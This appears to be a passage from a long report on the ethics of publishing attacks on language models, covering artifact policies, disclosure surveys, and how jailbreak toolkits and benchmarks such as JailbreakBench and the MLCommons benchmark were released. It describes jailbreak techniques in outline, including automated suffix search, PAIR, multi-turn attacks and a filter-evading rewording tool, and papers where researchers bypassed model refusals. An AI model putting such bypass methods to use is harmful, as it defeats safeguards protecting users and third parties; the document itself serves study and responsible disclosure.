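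USENIX had worded this exception more narrowly for the 2026 symposium. Authors could withhold artifacts to stop people from using adversarial methods before defences were in place. This suits a flaw that the vendor can patch, because the reason for secrecy ends once the patch is deployed. It is less clear how it would apply to the rewording tool if retraining stopped only 30% of the attacks. The new wording avoids this problem by not mentioning defences, but it doesn't specify how large the risk must be or when it ends.

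USENIX's calls for papers let authors withhold artifacts if they explain why. However, its *Ethics and open science policy*, a page from the artifact evaluators, says that failing to share artifacts publicly and permanently will lead to immediate rejection, even of a conditionally accepted paper. A researcher who took that literally might publish a dangerous tool just to avoid rejection.

IEEE S&P has a less strict policy, under which sharing artifacts is voluntary. Its organisers strongly encourage authors to openly share the artifacts from papers accepted for 2027, and a committee checks those that authors submit for availability, functionality and reproducibility. A group could therefore present a paper on an attack tool there and withhold the tool without having to argue for an exception.

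### The *Thorny Roses* survey and checklist

Kaffee and colleagues wanted something more specific to language technology, so they first asked people in the field what they already did about misuse. They advertised an anonymous survey on Twitter, Reddit and mailing lists from April to June 2022. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 finished, mostly from Europe and North America. Although one participant wrote "Please don't ruin science," people who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish.

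Of the respondents, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, said they did nothing to prevent misuse of their work. Another 22.7% tried to choose topics that seemed hard to misuse, which people who research attacks cannot do. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support they got from their institutions. The percentages are rough because the survey had so few respondents, and it took place before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar. Still, the share who did nothing is notable because the respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most.

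The respondents also commented on a draft definition of dual use, which many found too vague. The final version defines dual use as the malicious reuse of research artifacts developed without harmful intent. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because the rewording tool would count as dual use only when someone misused it.

Kaffee and colleagues' definition excludes technology whose primary uses are harmful, which makes attack tools hard to classify. The university group would call testing filters the primary use of its program and evasion a misuse. A critic could reply that the program's only function is to get abusive posts past a filter, so evasion is the primary use. The definition depends on the developers' intentions, which a stranger who downloads the program doesn't have to share.

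The checklist drawn from the survey has eight questions. The first five are about how someone could use the artifacts, and the last three about what the researchers and their institution have done. The questions are easiest to judge when applied to an actual case, so the table gives shortened versions with answers for the rewording tool.

| Question | Answer for the rewording tool |
|---|---|
| C1. Did you outline the intended use? | Yes, if the paper explains that the tool is for testing filters |
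| C2. Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | Yes: a state could train its monitoring software on reworded posts to recognise critics who disguise their language |
| C3. Could it have a military application? | Yes, for example in an army's online propaganda |
| C4. Could someone use it to harm or oppress a group? | Yes, by getting abuse of that group past the filter |
| C5. Could someone use it to manipulate people? | Yes, by producing many versions of a false claim that a filter would block |
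| C6. Did you use available resources to limit misuse? | Depends on the group |
| C7. Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse? | Depends on the university |
| C8. Did your institution's ethics board review the artifacts for dual use and approve them? | Depends on the university, and many boards only review research on human subjects |

Lent and colleagues object that research on attacking language models will typically get a "yes" to the checklist's questions about military use, harm to groups and manipulation. They conclude that the checklist doesn't help researchers in this field deal with misuse. The rewording tool gets a "yes" to all three questions and to the one about surveillance, which supports their objection.

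Part of the problem is that the questions cover only whether misuse is possible. Even machine translation would get a "yes" or two, since respondents to the survey associated it with surveillance and crime. It would be more useful to ask how much easier the artifact makes the misuse than existing tools do. The questions also apply to artifacts that researchers create but never release. The university group would give the same answers to C2 to C5 whether it published only its finding and deleted the code or put the code and all 5,000 posts online. Answers to the last three questions can differ, but the differences reflect the group's institution more than the danger of its tool.

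Kaffee and colleagues call checklists a starting point and hope that this one will get researchers talking about misuse. It can do that for attack research as well. The university group would probably think of harassers unprompted, but without the checklist it might not think of a government using the tool to improve its monitoring. The checklist was not meant to decide whether the group should publish, and it gives no guidance on that question once the group has identified such a use.

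### When consequences and duties conflict

The decision also depends on what kind of moral reasoning researchers use. In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, a 2023 paper that USENIX recommends to its authors, Kohno and colleagues constructed moral dilemmas for security researchers and analysed each using consequentialist and deontological reasoning. Consequentialist reasoning judges an action by its results, here by whether it produces the greatest net well-being. Deontological, or duty-based, reasoning holds that people have some rights that others must respect whatever the results.

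Lent and colleagues recount a dilemma about a medical device implanted in many patients. Researchers find a vulnerability in it, but the manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can repair the device. One reason to disclose the vulnerability is that the patients have a right to know about the risk so they can make their own decisions about their bodies. But disclosure would worry them without leading to a repair, so a researcher who cares only about their well-being might stay silent.

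In another dilemma, a researcher at a software company reviews an anonymous manuscript that describes a severe vulnerability in the company's product. Telling the company could protect many users but would violate the authors' right to confidential peer review. This time the consequences favour disclosure and the duty of confidentiality opposes it, so neither way of reasoning consistently favours openness. Lent and colleagues suggest that the authors could have prevented this dilemma by planning to tell the company before submitting the paper.

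The medical device resembles an old open-weight classifier that nobody maintains but a hundred small forums still use. Like the patients, the forums' users have a claim to know about the weakness. But a forum can switch classifiers much more easily than a patient can replace an implant, so disclosure would have better consequences here. Both ways of reasoning may well lead to the conclusion that the group should reveal the weakness. They could still lead to different conclusions about releasing the code, because users can learn that the classifier is unreliable without getting a program that defeats it.

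In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX asked authors to explain which course they chose and why, even if some of their principles supported a different one. USENIX doesn't tell authors which kind of reasoning to prefer, but they were not supposed to decide first and then look for an ethical argument to support the decision. A reviewer can check whether the explanation is there and makes sense, but can't tell whether the reasoning came before the decision.

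### The rewording tool under the USENIX guidelines

The organisers of the 2027 symposium still refer authors to the 2026 guidelines for examples and methods of analysis. These guidelines ask researchers to identify everyone the work might affect, describe the effects of both the research and its publication, and explain what they did to reduce harm. They suggest using the four Menlo principles for this. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) lists disclosing tools and methods as one way security research can help malicious actors. An analysis of the rewording tool would therefore have to cover harassers as well as the platform and its users.

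The guidelines would help the group before it publishes anything. If the group can test a rewording only by posting it, the experiment exposes real people to abuse. Under the guidelines, researchers should look for alternatives, even difficult ones, and scale down experiments on live services. The group could ask the platform for access to a test version of the classifier, or run a similar model on its own computers. It would have to weigh the risks before breaking the platform's terms of service.

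The group would also have to protect its members. Someone has to read the reworded posts to check that their meaning hasn't changed, and the guidelines cite hate speech research as an example of work that can harm researchers psychologically. The most junior members should be free to decide what is right for them, including whether to read the posts. Approval from a university ethics board wouldn't be enough, since such boards often know little about security research.

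Under the guidelines, researchers should tell the responsible company as soon as they discover a vulnerability, because someone else may find it independently and a fix takes time. If the vulnerability affects many companies, an organisation that coordinates disclosures may be a better first contact. Authors who submitted a paper to the 2026 symposium without first disclosing the vulnerability risked rejection unless they could give a convincing reason. The university group should therefore notify the platform before submitting its paper to the conference.

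The group gets much less guidance after that. Under the guidelines, publishing is risky until someone has mitigated the vulnerability, but they don't specify how much mitigation is enough. If the platform retrains its classifier and 70% of the attacks still work, the group has to decide for itself whether it can publish. It also has to decide which parts of the release to publish. For new methods of program analysis, which help both attackers and defenders find flaws, the guidelines advise researchers to think broadly about the good and bad effects. This is sensible advice for the rewording tool too, but it doesn't distinguish between publishing the method, the code and the 5,000 posts.

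The guidelines also cannot supply the numbers for weighing harms against benefits. In the earlier invented example, publication reduced attacks only if the platform's fix stopped more than 52% of them. One group might expect the fix to stop 60% and decide to publish, while another might expect 40% and decide not to. Under the guidelines, authors should state and justify assumptions like these. Both groups could do so honestly and satisfy the reviewers, although at least one would be wrong about the effects of publishing.

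## Do the authors of attack papers follow these rules?

Many don't, as far as their papers show. The best evidence comes from Lent and colleagues, who examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology from 2019 to 2024. About half discussed ethics, and none reported warning a vendor before publication. A second study, of papers that use language models for hacking, found more discussion of misuse but few steps to prevent it. Both studies covered only what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did.

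### How Lent and colleagues chose the papers

The 80 papers come from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers from natural language processing conferences and workshops. Lent and colleagues searched it for "security" together with attack terms such as "adversarial" or "backdoor", and checked titles and abstracts for relevance. Of the papers they kept, 33 were about adversarial examples and 33 were about backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model during training to make it misbehave later. The other 14 were about recovering private text from the numbers that represent it inside a model. Judging by titles and abstracts, 44 of the 80 presented only an attack, 30 only a defence and six both.

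For each paper, the researchers first looked for an ethics section. If there was none, they read the parts where authors usually reflect on their work, such as the limitations and the conclusion, then searched the whole text for words containing "ethic". They looked for discussion of misuse and disclosure in much the same way. They also followed links to code repositories to check whether they contained any code.

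To check their coverage, Lent and colleagues collected 223,078 works that cite 11 well-known papers in the field and kept those whose titles or abstracts mentioned security, attacks or defences. This left 2,782, of which about 200 had appeared at ACL conferences. The survey includes 70 of these ACL papers, or about 35%. That is a large share, but a keyword search doesn't produce a random sample, and we can learn little from the survey about the other 2,500 or so papers. They deliberately left out preprints, where many attack methods appear, because nobody has vetted their claims, and they fear that practice is worse in preprints.

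### What the papers contained

Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics at all. Only 37% mentioned that someone might misuse the work, and none discussed dual use or reported coordinated disclosure. The researchers classed 36% as functionally closed-source, meaning readers could not get the code. Most of these papers offered no code, but five linked to an empty repository or a dead page.

Authors also disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Some wrote that it had none, particularly when they were presenting a defence, and one paper called its defence impossible to misuse. Another defence paper warned that attackers could study its method to get around it.

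In the paper-by-paper coding that Lent and colleagues published, 19 of the 33 papers on backdoors mentioned misuse, but only eight of the 33 on adversarial examples did. The 22 papers that presented only an adversarial attack are the most similar to the rewording tool. Eighteen of them came with working code, and nine of those 18 didn't discuss ethics.

The share of papers that discuss ethics also shows little sign of rising steadily. None of the six papers from 2019 and 2020 discussed ethics, compared with 12 of 19 from 2021 and 11 of 20 from 2024. However, the numbers are small, and some of the papers come from workshops, which may have had different rules.

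### Why no paper reported warning a vendor

Lent and colleagues conclude that researchers in language technology have not yet adopted the norm of coordinated disclosure, and that criminals could exploit the weaknesses these papers reveal. The count of zero in 80 makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The 30 papers that presented only a defence will mostly have had no new weakness to report. Many of the others attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, which had no vendor to tell, or older models such as BERT. Lent and colleagues think that BERT's maker should still hear about attacks because so many people use the model. The lack of disclosure is harder to excuse in papers that attacked proprietary models, including OpenAI's, because a company could have acted on a warning.

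Some authors may also have warned a vendor without mentioning it in the paper. The survey might have missed brief mentions, since the researchers searched for words including "disclose" and "contact" but not "notify" or "report". It probably missed few, because they also read the sections where such a statement would normally appear.

There are also practical obstacles to informing vendors. Researchers are expected to test a method on many models. Once the program works, running it on 20 models instead of one takes mainly computing time, but informing 20 vendors means corresponding with each one separately. Some vendors are also hard to reach. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly recognised vulnerabilities in AI.

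Lent and colleagues measured these papers against the norms of computer security, but security researchers don't always write about ethics either. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. It found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%), a higher share than in the language-technology sample. Most of those papers were theoretical or proposed better designs, so the two samples aren't directly comparable. But 257 of the security papers (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Research on language technology therefore seems to lag behind security research more in warning vendors than in writing about ethics.

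### What Lent and colleagues recommend

Their first recommendation is to plan for harm from the start, considering both the harm a study could do and the harm of not doing it. Authors should describe these decisions in the main body of the paper instead of adding an ethics statement at the end.

The second concerns languages other than English. English appeared in 97% of the sampled papers. Attackers can get around a model's safety features by writing in a language for which it had little training data, so a weakness in one language can put everyone at risk. Lent and colleagues want researchers to study more of these languages, but with the consent of the people who speak them. They admit that waiting for consent could leave those speakers exposed for longer.

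Their advice on disclosure is the most relevant to attack tools. Researchers should contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and say in the paper that they did so. For an open-weight model, they should at least try to alert its maker or the platform that hosts it. If coordinated disclosure is impossible, they should try to inform others who are affected, decide whether it is appropriate to go public, and explain why.

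They should also release proof-of-concept code, a program that demonstrates the attack, "when appropriate". Those who withhold it should explain why and consider whether they should still publish the finding. This question is useful, but the answer can easily be yes, as with the unmaintained classifier that small forums still use.

This advice also makes the 36% figure harder to interpret. Lent and colleagues treat closed code mainly as a failing, because defenders then have to rebuild the attack before they can test against it. But a group that withheld a dangerous tool and explained why would be following their recommendations, and their survey would still count it as closed-source, along with groups that simply never uploaded their code.

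### Papers on language models that hack

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, looked more closely at what authors did about misuse. The latest version (2026) covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on programs in which a language model plans and carries out a break-in. They found 35 through a database of published research and another 19, all preprints, among works that cite two early papers on the subject. The sample includes several of their own papers.

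The hacking agents in these papers use a language model to attack other computers, rather than attacking a model, as programs like the rewording tool do. The likely victims are organisations with no connection to the model or the research. Most of the agents rely on known techniques, so there is usually no new software flaw to report. Only one paper describes a new flaw, which its authors reported to the vendor.

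Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven points, which they drew from the Menlo Report and the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe coded the papers first and discussed difficult cases with Cito. They then had two language models code the papers too and reviewed every disagreement together.

They found some ethical discussion in 68% of the papers, though only 37% had a separate section for it. Although 57% mentioned the risk of misuse, just 15% reported a concrete measure against it, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Far more papers, 91%, described measures to keep the agent from causing damage during the experiment, such as running it in an isolated environment. These measures protect the researchers' own network but don't prevent misuse by people who later download the agent.

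Researchers released the source code for 39% of the papers and printed the attack prompts without the full code in another 11%. They said they had withheld or restricted the code for security reasons in only 7%, and didn't mention availability in the other 43%. If the code for all of that 43% was kept private to prevent misuse, the 15% figure would be far too low. Happe and Cito calculated a generous upper limit that assumes this and also counts generic advice to defenders, and still found no countermeasure in 30% of the papers.

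Their finding about bypassed safeguards is the most relevant to attacks on models. Commercial language models often refuse to help with hacking, so in nine papers the researchers worked around the refusals, in effect using a jailbreak. None of the nine reported telling the model's provider. Happe and Cito, who wrote one of the nine early in their own work, suggest that researchers see the bypass as a by-product, not a finding. Providers may have learned little from a report if the tricks were already familiar, but the study doesn't assess how new they were.

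Happe and Cito want ethics statements to focus less on who could be harmed and more on what the authors did to prevent harm and what harm they accept. Their checklist asks authors to weigh harms against benefits, explain why they went ahead, and consider how better models would make the tool more dangerous. Authors should also report bypassed safeguards to the provider and tell defenders how to protect themselves. Happe and Cito doubt that the conferences' 2026 rules will achieve this, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing risks.

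### What the two studies leave open

The table compares the main results. The percentages for ethics and misuse are higher in the second study, but its papers are more recent and their potential for crime is more obvious, so the difference isn't evidence that one group of researchers is more conscientious.

| | Lent and colleagues | Happe and Cito |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Attacks on language technology, and defences | Language models that attack computers |
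| Papers | 80 peer-reviewed, 2019–2024 | 54 including preprints, 2023–2026 |
| Discussed ethics | 49% | 68% |
| Mentioned misuse | 37% | 57% |
| Released working code | 64% | 39% |
| Reported an attack on a model to its provider | None of 80 | None of the 9 that bypassed safeguards |

Neither study can show whether writing about ethics changed what researchers released. In the first sample, working code came with 21 of the 23 attack-only papers that discussed ethics and 11 of the 21 that didn't. Happe and Cito similarly found that authors mentioned misuse in 70% of papers released with code or prompts and 44% of those released without. Thinking about ethics evidently didn't lead most authors to keep their code private, but it probably didn't cause them to release it either. Demanding reviewers may ask for both an ethics section and code, and authors who publish a tool may feel more need to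 justify it.

The finished papers also don't show what researchers left out. A group might have removed its most dangerous prompts after discussing misuse, and it would still count as having released its code. Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out that such samples exclude research that authors abandoned or never published for ethical reasons. To measure the effect of ethical review, someone would have to ask researchers beforehand what they planned to release and compare this with what they published. Neither study tracked who used the released tools.

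There appears to be no later survey of attacks on language models that covers 2025 and 2026. Such a survey would also be harder to interpret, because USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory in 2025, so their presence no longer shows that authors chose to discuss ethics. Hantke and colleagues ended their count of ethics-related words in security papers at 2024 for this reason.

Some papers now address disclosure directly. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which presents an automated red-teaming tool, states that every vulnerability was reported to the model providers before publication. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), on attacks against language-model agents, was posted as a preprint while vendors were still being notified, so at least some may have had no advance notice. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over long conversations, says that vendors were not notified because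 the jailbreaks used well-known strategies and revealed no new vulnerability. Three papers are too few to show how common any of these practices is. A survey that recorded only whether vendors were warned would count *ADVERSA* as a failure, although its stated reason may be a good one.

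## How have attack toolkits and jailbreak benchmarks been released?

Researchers have openly released most attack tools and the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks. A jailbreak benchmark is a standard test that compares systems by how often jailbreaks get them to produce something harmful. The main exception comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops shared tests for AI. In 2026 it published results for eight named models but kept the attacks secret. Some companies have released part of their attack material and restricted the rest.

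### Attack libraries and open benchmarks

Two early libraries, TextAttack (2020) and OpenAttack (2021), each gathered many published attacks on text classifiers in one package. Such a library mainly saves its users, including harassers, the work of rebuilding the attacks from the papers. It doesn't have to reveal any new weakness to do this.

Researchers later built similar packages for jailbreaks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) lists eight packages and benchmarks for text models, including EasyJailbreak with 11 attacks and PandaGuard with 19. At least seven use the method that Zou and colleagues released in 2023, which automatically searches for a string of text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Other researchers clearly found the method useful, but the list can't show how many attackers did.

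*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zou and colleagues showed that such strings can transfer from one model to another. This made decisions about release harder, because if an attack developed on a downloadable model also works on a commercial chat service, publishing it can affect that service's users immediately.

Researchers who submit an attack to JailbreakBench (2024) must release the artifacts, as Maple and colleagues note, and the benchmark includes the jailbreak strings for several methods. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes its test set as 100 harmful requests in ten categories, chosen with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. Because the strings are available, researchers can test their defences against the same attacks and rerun tests to check results.

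The strings probably saved attackers little time or money against the models of that period. Robey reports that PAIR, a method in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a jailbreak. Someone with the code could replace a blocked string almost for free, so the code was more useful to an attacker than the strings. The comparison would be different for a model that costs thousands of dollars to break.

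HarmBench, also from 2024, is a framework for comparing automated attacks, with its own classifiers to judge the models' answers. Other teams can use it to check claims about defences. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) used 240 of its harmful requests to test defences against which automated attacks had reportedly succeeded less than 10% of the time. People who attacked the same defences over several turns of conversation succeeded more than 70% of the time. Using requests from a shared benchmark made it easier to see that the earlier tests had overstated the defences' strength.

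Open release also lets developers game a benchmark. They can train a model on the public prompts, or adjust its answers to suit a public judge, and get a better score without making the model any safer. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, an assessment of benchmarks, for the finding that most public ones have almost no longevity. To slow this down, the benchmark SORRY-Bench restricts access to its dataset and updates it in versions, while another, JBDistill, generates new prompts. Maple and colleagues object that neither project weighs the release of its test set and evaluator against the risk of misuse and gaming.

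### Companies that release part of their attacks

Li and colleagues worked with Scale, a company that does red teaming for commercial customers. They released 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, along with a guide to the tactics that Scale's red teamers had developed over dozens of projects. They removed jailbreaks that might contain sensitive information and did not release the complete set of model answers. Researchers must apply for access to the prompts, and the license forbids commercial use.

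Before the release, Li and colleagues informed the researchers who had developed the defences and gave them the dataset. They also had explicit permission to attack any proprietary models in the study, and lawyers checked the dataset against US export controls. They argued that publishing another collection would add little risk because many other handwritten jailbreaks were already in wide circulation. This argument is reasonable for familiar tactics but less convincing for jailbreaks that beat the leading defences of the time, because most of those already in circulation probably couldn't.

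Companies have also released programs that run such attacks. NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT are open-source toolkits for red teaming language models. Mozilla built a scanner on top of garak that adds a graphical interface, scheduled tests and comparisons between models. The scanner works on almost anything that accepts a prompt, including commercial chatbots.

A vendor that publishes a tool for attacking its own products can also run the tool before an attacker does and fix what it finds. Its customers may need the tool more than it does, because those who build chatbots on its model add their own instructions and data, which can introduce weaknesses the vendor never sees. The vendor can't test every such chatbot itself, though it will probably get some of the blame when one fails. Any vendor is likely to have these motives, even if its tool can cause harm.

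Mozilla gives similar reasons. Its security team, 0DIN, argues in *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* that many companies use AI without a red team or a clear idea of where they are exposed. The team says that keeping the tools private would make it "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker". Mozilla has less to lose from the release than Microsoft, since the scanner mostly exposes weaknesses in other companies' models.

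The release also advertises a paid, managed edition. The open version includes 179 probes (packaged attacks) contributed by the community and six from Mozilla's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. Customers of the managed edition get nearly 500 more probes before the techniques become public. This gives them time to prepare, but the safety of the arrangement depends on who can become a customer.

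### The MLCommons benchmark

Goel and colleagues released version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark as a draft in October 2025. They first gave each model ordinary harmful requests and recorded how often it answered safely. They then rewrote the requests using known jailbreaks and measured the difference, which they call the Resilience Gap:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe-response rate without attack} - \text{safe-response rate under attack}$$

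The draft covered 39 open-weight text models, 35 of which got lower grades under attack. It did not name the models. It listed the jailbreak techniques only as numbered tactics, such as "Tactic 1", and did not cite the papers they came from, although the attacks were already public. The organisers said they were privately describing the attacks to the owners of the tested systems.

Goel and colleagues justified this by comparing it to coordinated disclosure, which usually has an embargo of 30, 60 or 90 days. The comparison only partly fits. An embargo puts some pressure on the vendor because it ends on a known date, but MLCommons set no such date for its attack strings.

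MLCommons (2026) released version 0.7 of its jailbreak benchmark in a public code repository in February 2026. This version classifies jailbreaks that need only a single prompt and includes no test results. It sorts them into eight categories and 17 narrower mechanisms, according to how they get past a model's safeguards. Readers can therefore see what kinds of attack the benchmark is meant to cover, but not the attacks themselves.

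Version 1.0 was the first version to include the names of the graded models. Maple and colleagues took 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, such as hate, violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. They combined the requests with 12 jailbreak techniques but excluded one technique from the results because the automatic evaluator couldn't handle it properly. Across the eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points. The draft reported an average drop in safety of 19.81%, but it used different models, attacks and evaluators, so the two figures don't show that models became safer.

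Maple and colleagues published each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap, but they published results for each hazard and attack category only as averages over all the models. The rules for judging answers are also public. An evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 2 for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and separately from 0 to 2 for giving information that helps someone carry it out. The second score catches answers that condemn a crime and then explain how to commit it.

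They withheld the code, the rewritten prompts, the names of the techniques, and the automatic evaluator's models, instructions and thresholds. Authorised auditors and researchers can see this material under controlled conditions.

#### Two reasons for secrecy

MLCommons says it keeps its attacks secret to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training their models to pass the test. It takes all its techniques from published research, practitioners and community submissions, so the first reason can't depend on the techniques being new. But its staff also tried different settings for each technique on three models and kept the ones that worked best. The finished collection would save an attacker that work.

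Researchers who withhold an attack to prevent misuse would still tell the vendor everything, but those who withhold it to protect the test also have to keep the exact prompts from the vendor. Goel and colleagues had promised to describe the attacks privately to the models' owners. Maple and colleagues now recommend telling developers the general mechanism of a failure and the safety property it affects, but not the test prompts. That may be enough for a capable developer to work on the problem, but it is less information than a normal vulnerability report would provide.

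MLCommons gave the developers of the models in version 1.0 14 days' notice. Lent and colleagues recommend a much longer period of 60 to 90 days, but MLCommons's notice wasn't meant to give developers time to repair a newly found flaw. For an open-weight model, no notice period would be long enough to replace every downloaded copy. MLCommons also showed preliminary results and its disclosure plans to members and outside experts before publication.

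Keeping the prompts secret limited the choice of models too. To test a commercial chat service, MLCommons would have to send its prompts to the company's servers, where the company might keep them. With open-weight models, it could control what happened to the data. It also avoided commercial services because their terms may forbid this kind of testing. Version 1.0 therefore does not directly test the closed models that many people use, but MLCommons plans to include them in later versions.

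#### Results that could themselves be dangerous

MLCommons also had to decide how much detail about each model was safe to publish. For each hazard, its staff considered how severe and reversible the worst realistic harm would be, and whether attackers lacked information or physical materials. They treated every decision to publish as irreversible.

Maple and colleagues were most cautious about indiscriminate weapons, where the need for specialised knowledge is a major obstacle for attackers. They expect never to publish more than the average across all models for this hazard. An attacker could use a table of results by model to find the one that gave the most help with weapons, even if no prompts were published.

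Maple and colleagues expect to make the opposite choice for child sexual exploitation and publish results for individual models in future. This hazard is also extremely serious, and none of the content has a lawful purpose, but child-safety experts told MLCommons that the detailed results would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

MLCommons didn't publish either set of results for individual models in version 1.0, because its measurements weren't accurate enough. The automatic evaluator still made more mistakes than intended, and the samples were small, at 24 requests per hazard. MLCommons accepted a member's suggestion that results this sensitive should appear only with margins of error. A false claim that a particular model helps people exploit children could harm its developer and mislead organisations relying on the result.

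### How outsiders can check a score they can't reproduce

The most direct check is for someone independent to examine the secret material. MLCommons keeps the prompts, answers, human ratings and scoring records for this purpose. It says the checks so far have included a review of the attack code by one member organisation. An auditor with no stake in the results would be more convincing, because members help to design the benchmark and some of them are companies that build AI models.

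Auditors also need to know that they are seeing the material behind the published score. Goel and colleagues recommend keeping timestamps and a registry of hashes for each test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. If an organisation publishes the hash with the score, an auditor can later confirm that nobody has replaced the file, though the hash doesn't show whether the prompts in it were any good.

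Outsiders without special access can still check some of the rules. Maple and colleagues chose models mainly by downloads in the previous month, with at most one model per company in each of two size classes. Anyone with the same download figures can check whether they followed this rule. The original harmful requests came from a public set of about 12,000, so outsiders can also run that set on the same models to roughly estimate how safe the models are when not under attack.

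Another option is to test the conclusion with different attacks. Because the eight models are open-weight and the classification is public, a university group could choose its own jailbreaks from each category and apply the published rules for judging answers. Its scores would differ, but a similar ranking of the models would be good evidence that the ranking didn't depend on MLCommons' particular choices. A different ranking would be harder to interpret, since the group couldn't see which techniques caused the difference.

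A benchmark's results depend heavily on which attacks it includes. In version 0.5, the two most effective tactics greatly lowered safety scores, while Tactic 19 had almost no effect. All tactics counted equally, so a different mix would have changed the scores. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and want the mix to represent the attacks that systems face in practice. Readers can't judge whether it does without knowing what the tactics are.

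Published error rates help outsiders interpret a score. According to MLCommons, the evaluator in version 0.5 had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. Suppose that it misses 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 29.7% of safe ones. If $u$ is the true share of unsafe answers, the evaluator will on average report

$$0.829u + 0.297(1-u) = 0.297 + 0.532u$$

If a model never gave an unsafe answer, the evaluator would still label about 30% of its answers unsafe. If attacks raised the true share of unsafe answers from 10% to 30%, the reported share would rise only from 35% to about 46%. The evaluator would make the model look much less safe than it is, but would report only about half of the increase caused by the attacks. This assumes that the evaluator is equally accurate with and without a jailbreak, which is doubtful because some jailbreaks make a model answer in code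 or as part of a story.

Some problems become known only because the organisers report them. One attack in version 1.0 used a small Qwen model to write its prompts, and the same model was among the eight tested. The benchmark's rules forbid this overlap because an attack developed on a model may work unusually well against it. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap after running the test and kept the results, but they calculated how much it could have affected them.

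If $R$ is the model's unsafe rate averaged over 11 attacks and $r$ is its rate for the affected attack, then removing that attack lowers the average by

$$R - \frac{11R-r}{10} = \frac{r-R}{10}$$

Since $r$ can't be more than 1, the change can't exceed $(1-R)/10$. If $R$ were 0.3, for example, the change would be at most 7 percentage points. Readers can check this limit without seeing any prompts, but they could not have discovered the overlap themselves because the attack's identity is secret.

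Averages can hide other problems. The three smaller models had a mean Resilience Gap of about 21 percentage points, which implies that the five larger ones were on average about as safe under attack as without it. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have been robust or may have failed to understand the rewritten requests. Maple and colleagues mention two other possible explanations: the evaluator made errors, or the models refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. An auditor with the answers could investigate these explanations, but a reader with only the scores can't.

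Publishing everything wouldn't guarantee that outsiders get the same result either. MLCommons couldn't reproduce some of the success rates in the original attack papers. Some researchers count an attack as successful if the model doesn't refuse, while others require the model to give useful harmful information. Newer models may also resist an old attack. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks it covers and where its results apply. Evaluators can share this information without releasing the prompts, and readers who have the prompts may still need it to interpret the score.

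### What changed when the targets were products

The table compares cases in which the organisers gave reasons for their choices or built those choices into their rules.

| Release | Available to anyone | Restricted or withheld | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench (2024) | Requests, attack strings and evaluation settings | No restriction on submitted attack artifacts | Reproducible results |
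| Li and colleagues (2024) | Findings and a guide to tactics | Prompts on application, sensitive jailbreaks and the full set of answers withheld | Support for defence research at little added risk |
| Mozilla's scanner | Code and 185 probes | Nearly 500 newer probes for paying customers | Help for organisations without a red team |
| MLCommons v0.5 (2025) | Method and anonymous results | Attacks and the papers they came from | Preventing misuse and protecting the test |
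| MLCommons v1.0 (2026) | Named models' overall scores, classification and judging rules | Attacks, code and detailed results for each model | Preventing misuse, protecting the test and avoiding inaccurate claims |

Mozilla and others have continued to release tools, so the cases don't show a steady move towards secrecy. But attacks on products involve people who have little reason to care about a research classifier. Li and colleagues got permission before attacking proprietary models, and MLCommons notified developers before publishing their scores. None of the papers in Lent and colleagues' survey reported giving such a warning. Vendors also have a commercial reason to do well on a public test, which makes them more likely to game it.

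Publishing a benchmark score can now help attackers. A university group can report that its own experimental classifier fails half the time without endangering anyone, because nobody relies on that classifier. A similar report about a popular chat model warns customers to be careful, but it also shows attackers which model to target. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) illustrates this risk when it warns that someone refused by one model can try another.

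FAR.AI named the models it tested, reporting 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in tests that covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other threats. MLCommons won't publish individual models' results on weapons. The difference may be justified, because FAR.AI tested commercial services whose owners can improve the safeguards for every user at once. Bad publicity might lead the developer of an open-weight model to release a safer version, but an attacker could keep using the old one.

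## What can be withheld from a release, and does withholding it reduce harm?

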